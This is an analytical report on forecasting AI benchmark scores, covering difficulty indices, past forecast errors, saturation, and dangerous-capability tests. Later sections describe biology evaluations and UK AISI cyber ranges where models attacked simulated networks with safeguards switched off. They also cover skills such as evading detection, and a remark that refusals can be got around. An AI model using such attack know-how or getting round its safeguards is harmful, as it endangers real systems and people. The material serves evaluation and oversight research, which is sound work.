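Faulty items, for example, lowered FrontierMath scores below the benchmark's curve. The curve fitted to the 2025 scores predicts about 70% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has an index value of 161.7. The model scored 52% on the faulty version of Tiers 1–3 and about 87% on the repaired one. The prediction is approximate because Epoch AI has refitted the index since 2025, but a small shift in the scale would not explain errors of nearly 20 points in both directions.

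The formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it counts points lost to faulty items as difficulty. Suppose 43% of a benchmark's items are impossible and the sound ones have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. The score then reaches 50% at an index value of about 160, so a curve through that point overstates the difficulty of the sound items by about ten points. Errors in estimated difficulty also affect the estimated abilities of the models tested. The ranking of the models is less affected, because a faulty item often lowers all their scores by the same amount.

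Another problem is that most models score close to zero on the new benchmarks at the top of the scale. The curve is nearly flat at such scores, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the method overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. In the earlier example with three models, a drop in the linking model's score on the hard benchmark from 4% to 2% would raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 0.7 units, while a drop from 52% to 50% would raise it by only 0.08.

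As older benchmarks saturate, estimates for the best models depend on fewer tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about five and a half months of progress, while the interval for GPT-5.1 covers only about two months. GPT-5.1's interval is narrower partly because the scale fixes the value of GPT-5, which is close to GPT-5.1. But informative tests are also becoming scarcer. FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, can barely separate GPT-6 Astra from a better model, because GPT-6 Astra has solved all but one of its problems.

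*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index's units are arbitrary too, comparing it to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on both scales. This matters more for claims about acceleration than for how models rank.

### More than one skill

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlation for benchmarks that cover a long period. The correlation could be lower among models released in the same month.

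The index's errors reflect differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, general capability, explained about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer-based tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

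The analysis offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many separate skills at once. Scores would look much the same either way, but if the skills are separate, some of the hardest items could stay unsolved while the index keeps rising, because they need a skill that developers have neglected.

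The limits of a single ability score are clearer when the scale includes people. Average people score 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while highly skilled people working outside their field score 22% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both people and models. A Bayesian version of the index, released in August 2026, therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each of nine human groups: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. It placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts on fluid intelligence.

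Estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating one, and the available scores filled only 6% of the table. The fit settled on one set of skills only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as able as generalists on every skill and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecasts by years. No frontier models had taken the older question-answering tests, so the estimates of these models' ability on that axis came from the assumptions.

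Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show that a model is unusually strong in one field. But *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering in the long run.

### What averages leave out

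Separate indices for each skill would still use average scores. Ho and colleagues chose averages so they could cover more benchmarks, many of which don't publish results for individual items. With averages, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the answers would be the same.

For a forecaster interested in one hard item, the larger problem is that an average doesn't show how hard that item is. The forecaster can get a rate of progress from the index, but needs results on the item itself, or other evidence of its difficulty, to work out how many points away it is.

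## In which direction have forecasts of benchmark scores been wrong?

Since 2021, forecasters have made their largest errors by badly underestimating models on benchmarks where scores were still close to zero. Their forecasts were more accurate in the middle of the range. They clearly overestimated progress on only one benchmark, where the best score was already above 70%. If forecasters tend to overlook a benchmark's hardest items, they should make this kind of error, predicting the final gains too early.

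### The record since 2021

Three groups of forecasters supply most of the dated predictions. Steinhardt commissioned the first group's forecasts of AI benchmark scores in 2021, as described in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (2022). The second group was the 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) who took part in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. The third group was the 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their answers.

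The table combines these with Epoch AI's projection for FrontierMath. MATH contains contest problems, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

| Forecast | Score at the time | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, mid-2022 | about 5% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
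| MMLU, mid-2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (made in 2022) | no medal | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | gold in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, first half of 2026 | 29% | 70% | 52% on the old version, 87% on the repaired one |
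| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

### Forecasts that started near zero

The 2021 forecast for MATH was the least accurate. *AI's bewildering rate of change* lists the prediction as 12.7%, and models scored about four times that. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the actual score was in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and experts had also expected less progress.

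The interface of Hypermind, the forecasting platform, limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than they were. One forecaster, in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, thought this might explain the miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above the top of their range even without the limit.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Experts gave a 21.4% chance to the MATH result that models later achieved, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Their average probabilities across MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the olympiad gold medal were 24.6% and 9.7%, respectively. These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual amount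 was 0.01 million.

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, AI models scored under 2% on it. Epoch AI asked leading mathematicians for their impressions of some of its research-level problems. Terence Tao thought that "in the near term" solving them would take either an expert in the area or someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with AI and algebra software.

Tao gave no date, so whether the remark was wrong depends on how long the near term is. A year later, models had solved only nine of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, so Tao was largely right if the near term was a year. But GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the tier's remaining problems in September 2026, 22 months after the launch, which makes Tao wrong if the near term was several years. Epoch AI had suggested in 2025 that brute-force calculation might make some problems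 easier than they had seemed to mathematicians.

Forecasting is hardest when scores are near zero because there is no trend to extend. Epoch AI's method for predicting capabilities in 2030 requires a benchmark on which models have already made progress. In September 2025, it gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task without such progress. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems. Epoch AI had made no prediction about theorem proving, so this wasn't a failed forecast, but anyone who took the lack of a trend to mean that the goal was distant would have been badly wrong.

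The survey's forecasts of FrontierMath scores went from too low to too high after a first jump in scores. Some people answered before OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored about 25%, and others answered afterwards, but all were predicting the same score on the same date. The median early answer was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median later answer was around 10% above it. The early group had seen no sign of progress, and the later group probably made too much of a single jump.

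### The middle of the range

Once scores had started to rise, the survey's forecasts were fairly accurate. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low by 13 and 20 percentage points. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also judges the combined forecast about right on benchmarks. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges did contain it, so respondents' confidence was reasonable too.

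However, half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more inclined than most people to predict fast progress. Those who expected this to happen later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the large error on Cybench. Some respondents relied on an impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. This second group may have been right about the models' abilities but wrong about what companies would publish.

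The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath may have been partly luck. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the score to clearly pass 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. When the result was 40.7%, the reviewer concluded that these labels were a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. The faulty problems found in the June 2026 audit may also have lowered the score. If the best model had failed every problem that Epoch AI later repaired or removed, its 40.7% would correspond to about 71% of the sound ones. In that case, the survey's median would have been about 30 points too low as a forecast of performance on sound problems.

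### Six methods tested against past scores

The survey collected people's judgements, which are hard to reproduce. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, instead compared six explicit methods, chose one and published forecasts for three benchmarks.

All six methods start from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from ability to the score. One measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

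Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight lines only to models that had set a record when they were released, because they wanted to predict the best score at each date. They fitted the second curve to all models, because they assumed that models of equal ability get the same score, whether or not they are leading models.

To test the methods, they took 38 models with scores on six older benchmarks and divided them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points:

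| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 did best. The real forecasts used the second-best route, from release date through Elo, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Developers had also stopped publishing training compute for most of their leading models.

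This test gives little information about long forecasts, because some of the test periods lasted only two months and each contained few record-setting models. The published forecasts, from February 2025, extended almost a year ahead.

The forecasts also depend on the agent, meaning the program and tools that let a model carry out a task. Pimpale and colleagues gave 17 models a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this agent, compared with 62.2% with the best public agent for that model. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best public ones.

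| Benchmark and agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Result around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best public agent | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | 76.4% |
| Cybench, best public agent | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, METR's agent | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the two SWE-bench forecasts as 85% and 55%, which makes little difference. The 76.4% is Gemini 3 Pro's score with Vals AI's minimal tools, which are similar but not identical to the simple agent. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

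Three of the four forecasts were too low, by 16 points or more on the two percentage scales. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they fitted their curves mostly to models that predated reasoning models, which use much more computing power on each answer. The simple-agent forecast had the largest error. The researchers expected the best public agents to stay about 33 points ahead of simple ones, but the actual gap was about five, perhaps because newer models could plan and check their own work without an elaborate program to guide them.

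Only the forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was too high. It came from a fitted curve but nearly matched the survey's median of 88%, which was based on hundreds of people's answers. Some respondents had also reasoned from an S-curve, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part.

### The last stretch

Of the benchmarks in this record, SWE-bench Verified best supports the claim that hard items delay saturation. Its top score rose by only nine points in 2025 and had not changed by February 2026. In its review, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had stopped scores at 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and its own runs of many models had together solved 87% of the problems. It thought that some problems might still be too hard for the models, or that the stall might be due to chance.

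A forecaster who assumed the slowdown was permanent would have made a larger error than the optimists. A logistic curve through scores of 71.7% and 80.9%, one year apart, reaches 97% almost four years after the second score. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% after only eight months, by September 2026. Memorised solutions and differences between agents may explain some of the gain, but they probably don't explain why it came more than three years earlier than the curve predicted.

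Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. For the best agents, their central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Scores passed 90% between February and September 2026, so the estimate was at most about six months too early. For simple agents, they expected this in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late.

The FrontierMath forecast is harder to judge. In October 2025, Epoch AI considered a score of 70% plausible in the first half of 2026, because most of the gain could come from reliably solving problems that models had already solved at least once. The forecast was too high for the original test, though the faulty problems may have made 70% impossible for any model. For the version that Epoch AI released on June 12, the forecast was right about the date but 17 points too low, based on Claude Fable 5's score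 as reported by The Decoder.

The small play-money prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* is a similar case. It gave a 57% chance that models would reach that score by the end of 2026, with 2026 the most likely year. Models reached it in June, again only on the repaired version. The traders' 43% chance of a later date allowed for delay from a heavy tail of hard problems, but the tail didn't delay this result.

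Scores on other benchmarks stalled near the top for different reasons. On MMLU and SWE-bench Pro, faulty items left little room for improvement. The sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a better example of a tail of difficult items, because it was sound and much harder than the other problems. However, models got a perfect score on the 2026 paper.

### How common are plateaus?

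These cases are well known because something notable happened to them. Akhtar and colleagues provide a broader view with their index for 60 language benchmarks. They take the highest and fifth-highest scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap between them by an estimate of its statistical error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. They use its square root to stop very large tests from dominating the results. An index close to 1 means the five scores are too close to tell apart. They call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above. If the top scores are 90% and 86%, the index is 0.86 for a test with 400 questions but 0.47 for one with 10,000.

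Of the 29 benchmarks above that level, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, and the rise in the average index with age was not statistically significant. The total of 29 also depends on choices in the formula. When n was used instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category (of five), although their ranking changed little.

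Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with hidden questions were as saturated as public ones, though only four in the sample had hidden questions. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better, but they were 16 months newer on average.

Two features did correlate with lower saturation: a large number of questions and selection of the questions by experts. Part of the relationship with the number of questions is built into the index, as the example with 400 and 10,000 questions shows. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend replacing questions regularly and covering a broad range of skills. Their evidence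 for this is mostly qualitative, and they had excluded one of their examples of breadth, BIG-Bench, from the sample for lack of suitable data.

The study's main limitation for forecasters is that it took only one snapshot of each benchmark. It shows how often the top models' scores are bunched together, but not how long they stay that way or whether the cause is hard questions, faulty questions or a skill the models lack. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, so faults are a plausible explanation in many cases.

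### How far the record generalises

Most of these results fit a rule that forecasts are too low at the start and too high near the end, but the evidence for the second half of the rule comes from a single benchmark. The survey and Pimpale and colleagues overestimated the same score, so they aren't independent evidence. The survey's five results also came from the same year and largely the same generation of models. If reasoning models had arrived a year later, all five scores would probably have been lower.

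Most forecasts are also about famous benchmarks, the ones developers try hardest to improve on. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. The hard items on an obscure test may stay unsolved for longer because nobody is working on them. Akhtar and colleagues' sample has a similar bias, since they chose benchmarks that developers often report or researchers often cite.

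A more basic problem is that forecasters tend to ask about round numbers such as 80% or 90%, scores that even a heavy tail delays only slightly. In the earlier comparison with a bell curve, the heavy tail delayed a score of 90% by about three months and a score of 99% by almost three and a half years. None of the forecasts in this record concerns a score of 99%, and companies often stop reporting a benchmark before models reach that score, as they did with MMLU.

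## What do the hardest items show in tests for dangerous capabilities?

Developers use a model's failures on test items as evidence that the model is still below their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. This evidence weakens as models solve the hard items.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that all its member companies have published frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

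### Proving an ability and ruling it out

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Better tools or more computing power might also turn failures into successes.

The difficulty of the failed items also matters. To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators need items that a dangerous model would probably solve. Suppose the threshold is 5 on an IRT ability scale, a model's true ability is 3, and every item has a discrimination of 1. On ten items of difficulty 4, a model at the threshold would solve about seven and this model about three. A score of three is about 55 times as likely from a model at 3 as from a model at 5, so it is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold.

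Now suppose the ten items have a difficulty of 8. This model will probably fail them all, but so will most models at the threshold. A model at 3 is only 1.5 times as likely to fail all ten as a model at 5.

The most useful items for ruling out an ability therefore lie between the model's level and the threshold. If N is the number of items, T the threshold and F the cumulative distribution of difficulty, their number is:

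N × (F(T) − F(θ))

This number falls to zero as the model's ability θ approaches T, however many harder items remain. A heavy tail can therefore give false reassurance. If a fifth of a benchmark's items are unsolved but all of them are harder than the dangerous task, they give little reason to think the model can't do that task.

### When the useful items run out

By early 2026, evaluators were running short of useful items for some abilities. GPQA's science questions were extremely hard for models in early 2024, but models saturated them about a year later. METR's suite of timed software tasks was also nearly saturated.

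Replacing such tests gets more expensive as models improve. If two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, the evaluators need 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which costs about a million dollars at $300 an hour. Writing the tasks and having people attempt them takes months, and models may saturate the new benchmark before it is finished. If progress continues at the pace of early 2026, benchmarks built by the end of 2026 may be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models of mid-2027.

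Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds for the next safety level, ASL-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the model's system card, quoted in *The Memo* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. The tests therefore no longer helped rule out ASL-4. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's risk report, the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff for this conclusion.

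Critics objected to the method more than to the conclusion. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, agrees that Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards but argues that "the system for that has broken down". It considers every other company's system worse. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises the reliance on a small survey and qualitative impressions. It notes that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one test with an experimental setup. The test's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

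The survey had an advantage over the tests because it addressed the threshold directly. The staff could also draw on their experience of using the model for real research. But they work for the company whose product they were judging, and 16 colleagues may share the same blind spots. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so judgements of this kind are imprecise.

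A test may run out of useful items because the model has really crossed the threshold, in which case a better benchmark would not give a reassuring answer either. It matters what a developer does when its tests can't settle whether that has happened. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. For Opus 4.6's AI research abilities, Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement and did not move to the next level of protections.

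*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes comparing models' answers to items they already solve, which could help to rank models whose scores have converged. But evaluators still need unsaturated items to check the rankings, and a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is above or below a threshold.

### Biology: written questions and laboratory work

Written tests of dangerous biological knowledge saturated early. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common question sets, two were largely saturated by June 2025. The third was the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to solve problems in laboratory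 work. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and models had already scored higher.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is very hard to interpret. Knowing the answers may be necessary for making a weapon but is far from sufficient. The questions don't measure the manual skill people learn by practising in a laboratory, or access to equipment and materials. A model could therefore score 100% without being tested on the hardest part of the real task. By contrast, a benchmark with a heavy tail includes the hardest items, which keep the score down.

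It is unclear how much these omissions matter. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons. Still, they think Anthropic was largely justified in its precautions for Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the risk either.

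In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to analyze individual questions in biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer gave useful information about models, though a frontier of tasks still separated them. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

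Part of this result is unavoidable, because once models have solved the easy tasks, they can improve only on the hard ones. But it shows that models were making progress on the hard tasks, which average scores can hide. If every recent model solves 90 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, a new model that also solves half of the other ten scores only five points higher.

Some biology items may go unsolved because the model refuses to answer them, even though it could. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several biology benchmarks and has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models nevertheless score below older ones from the same family, because their developers have trained or set them up to refuse risky questions. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions but refuses 30 of those 90. It scores 60%, and the refused questions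 look too hard for it. Anyone who gets around the safeguards can get those 30 answers at once, so evaluators who want to find the limits of a model's ability need to test it without safeguards.

Trials with people measure part of what written questions leave out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two such trials. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure as people with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. In the other, 153 participants did the work in a laboratory, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages.

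*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Manual skill was therefore only part of the barrier. Newer models give correct advice more often, so the part caused by the models' weaknesses has shrunk, while the manual part may be as large as before. Because these trials take months, their results usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

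How close a model brings its user to causing harm also depends on who the user is. CSIS compares a person's existing resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. A novice without materials or a laboratory may be far from causing harm even with excellent advice, but the same advice could be enough for a trained team, so a single score can't represent both cases.

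### Cyber: three simulated networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test much more of the real task, because the whole attack takes place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and directs models to attack them. These ranges vary greatly in difficulty:

| Range | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small company network, weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs (April 2026) | A newer version completed 6 of 10 (May 2026) |
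| Cooling Tower: focused on systems that control physical equipment | Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it (April 2026) | The newer version completed it (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy: company network with stronger defences | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run | GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11 finished runs, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 (reported December 2026) |

The Last Ones, a test of cyber capabilities, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Forecasters could not have predicted the change from the number of completed runs, which was zero for every earlier model, but the average number of steps showed that models were getting closer.

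As in Epoch AI's ten-step example, a small gain on each step makes a large difference over a long chain. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of individual steps to complete 30% of runs, and about 98.4% to complete 60%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports an improvement between the April and May versions of Mythos Preview that a per-step gain of this size could explain.

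AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it later built harder ones, of which Zero Energy was the hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range had stronger security controls and that its designers had not deliberately left a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

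According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. These results placed its ability somewhere between the two ranges but did not show how close it was to solving the harder one. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The five hours in the headline must be one of the faster runs, since the median was 15.4 hours.

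Greater reliability probably doesn't explain the whole change. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, according to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra also cost less than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of $168 per run compared with $429.

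The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended.

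The network was also unusual because it was small, had no real users or old equipment, and ran entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. A real network might be harder to attack because people are actively defending it, or easier because parts of it have been neglected. AISI notes that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results. The twenty-three successes show that the models can defeat this network, but not how they would do against a well-staffed security team.

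### The attacks that models still fail

Each of AISI's ranges is a single long task, so a model's result on it can change from zero to nearly 100% within one generation. Tests made up of many separate targets show a more gradual pattern. The security company Irregular built FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware and contain no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

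| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The test has plenty of unsolved items, but its lower three labels were a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so that label may be more reliable.

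Progress also differed between skills. On Irregular's smaller, self-contained challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. At evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. The Zero Energy result didn't test that skill, because nobody was watching the network for intruders.

In cybersecurity, therefore, models have suddenly become able to solve some of the hard tasks but still fail at others. In biology, models quickly came to do well on the written questions, and much of what remains is physical work that the questions don't cover. CSIS attributes the faster progress in cybersecurity partly to training, which favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Attacks on computers also need no materials or laboratory.

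OpenAI acted before models had solved the hardest items. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, paused internal work that used the model without meeting the new requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. By then Astra had scored 100% on one public benchmark. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts direct the model at a well-protected browser and operating system, and Astra produced working attacks on both.

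Irregular, by contrast, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have got better results from the model. On OpenAI's assessment, Astra had crossed the threshold while every Elite challenge was still unsolved, so those challenges were too hard to help rule out the Critical level.

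## How should a forecaster model the hardest remaining items?

A forecaster who wants to know when models will solve the hardest items on a benchmark can work through seven steps:

1. Decide which items the threshold depends on.
2. Audit the unsolved items for faults.
3. Get results for each item, including repeated attempts.
4. Estimate each item's difficulty, with only a lower bound for items that no model has solved.
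5. Fit several tail shapes and several growth curves.
6. Give a range of dates for the items that matter, not for the average score.
7. Update the forecast when a model solves an item for the first time.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the best model solves 85. An audit finds that six of the other 15 are faulty. The threshold is 99% of the valid items, and the best models gain one unit of ability a year.

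### Starting from the threshold

The wording of a threshold often determines which items matter. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws or by devising new kinds of attack, so the forecaster should estimate a date for each and take the earlier one. The date for exploiting flaws depends on the hardest severity level, because the definition requires exploits at every level.

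In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put out a call for proposals for benchmarks built around specific dangers. It preferred tasks that are bottlenecks on a route to catastrophe, and wanted benchmarks to include the hardest tasks on that route. To score highly, a model should have to work out the subtasks for itself and chain them together without supervision. A high score would then provide strong evidence, which most existing tests could not, that a model can cause serious harm.

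A model may reach an important capability threshold without solving a benchmark's hardest items. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, even though the model solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. A forecast based on when models will solve those challenges could therefore give too late a date for reaching the Critical level.

### Faults and repeated attempts

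Removing the six faulty items from the made-up benchmark leaves 94 valid ones, of which the model solves 85, or 90.4%. A forecaster who skipped the audit would start from 85% and, assuming difficulty follows a bell curve, expect a score of 99% in about 1.3 years. But a model that solved every valid item would score only 94% on the full benchmark, so scores would never reach 99%. Auditors should also read a sample of the solved items, since faulty tests can pass wrong answers.

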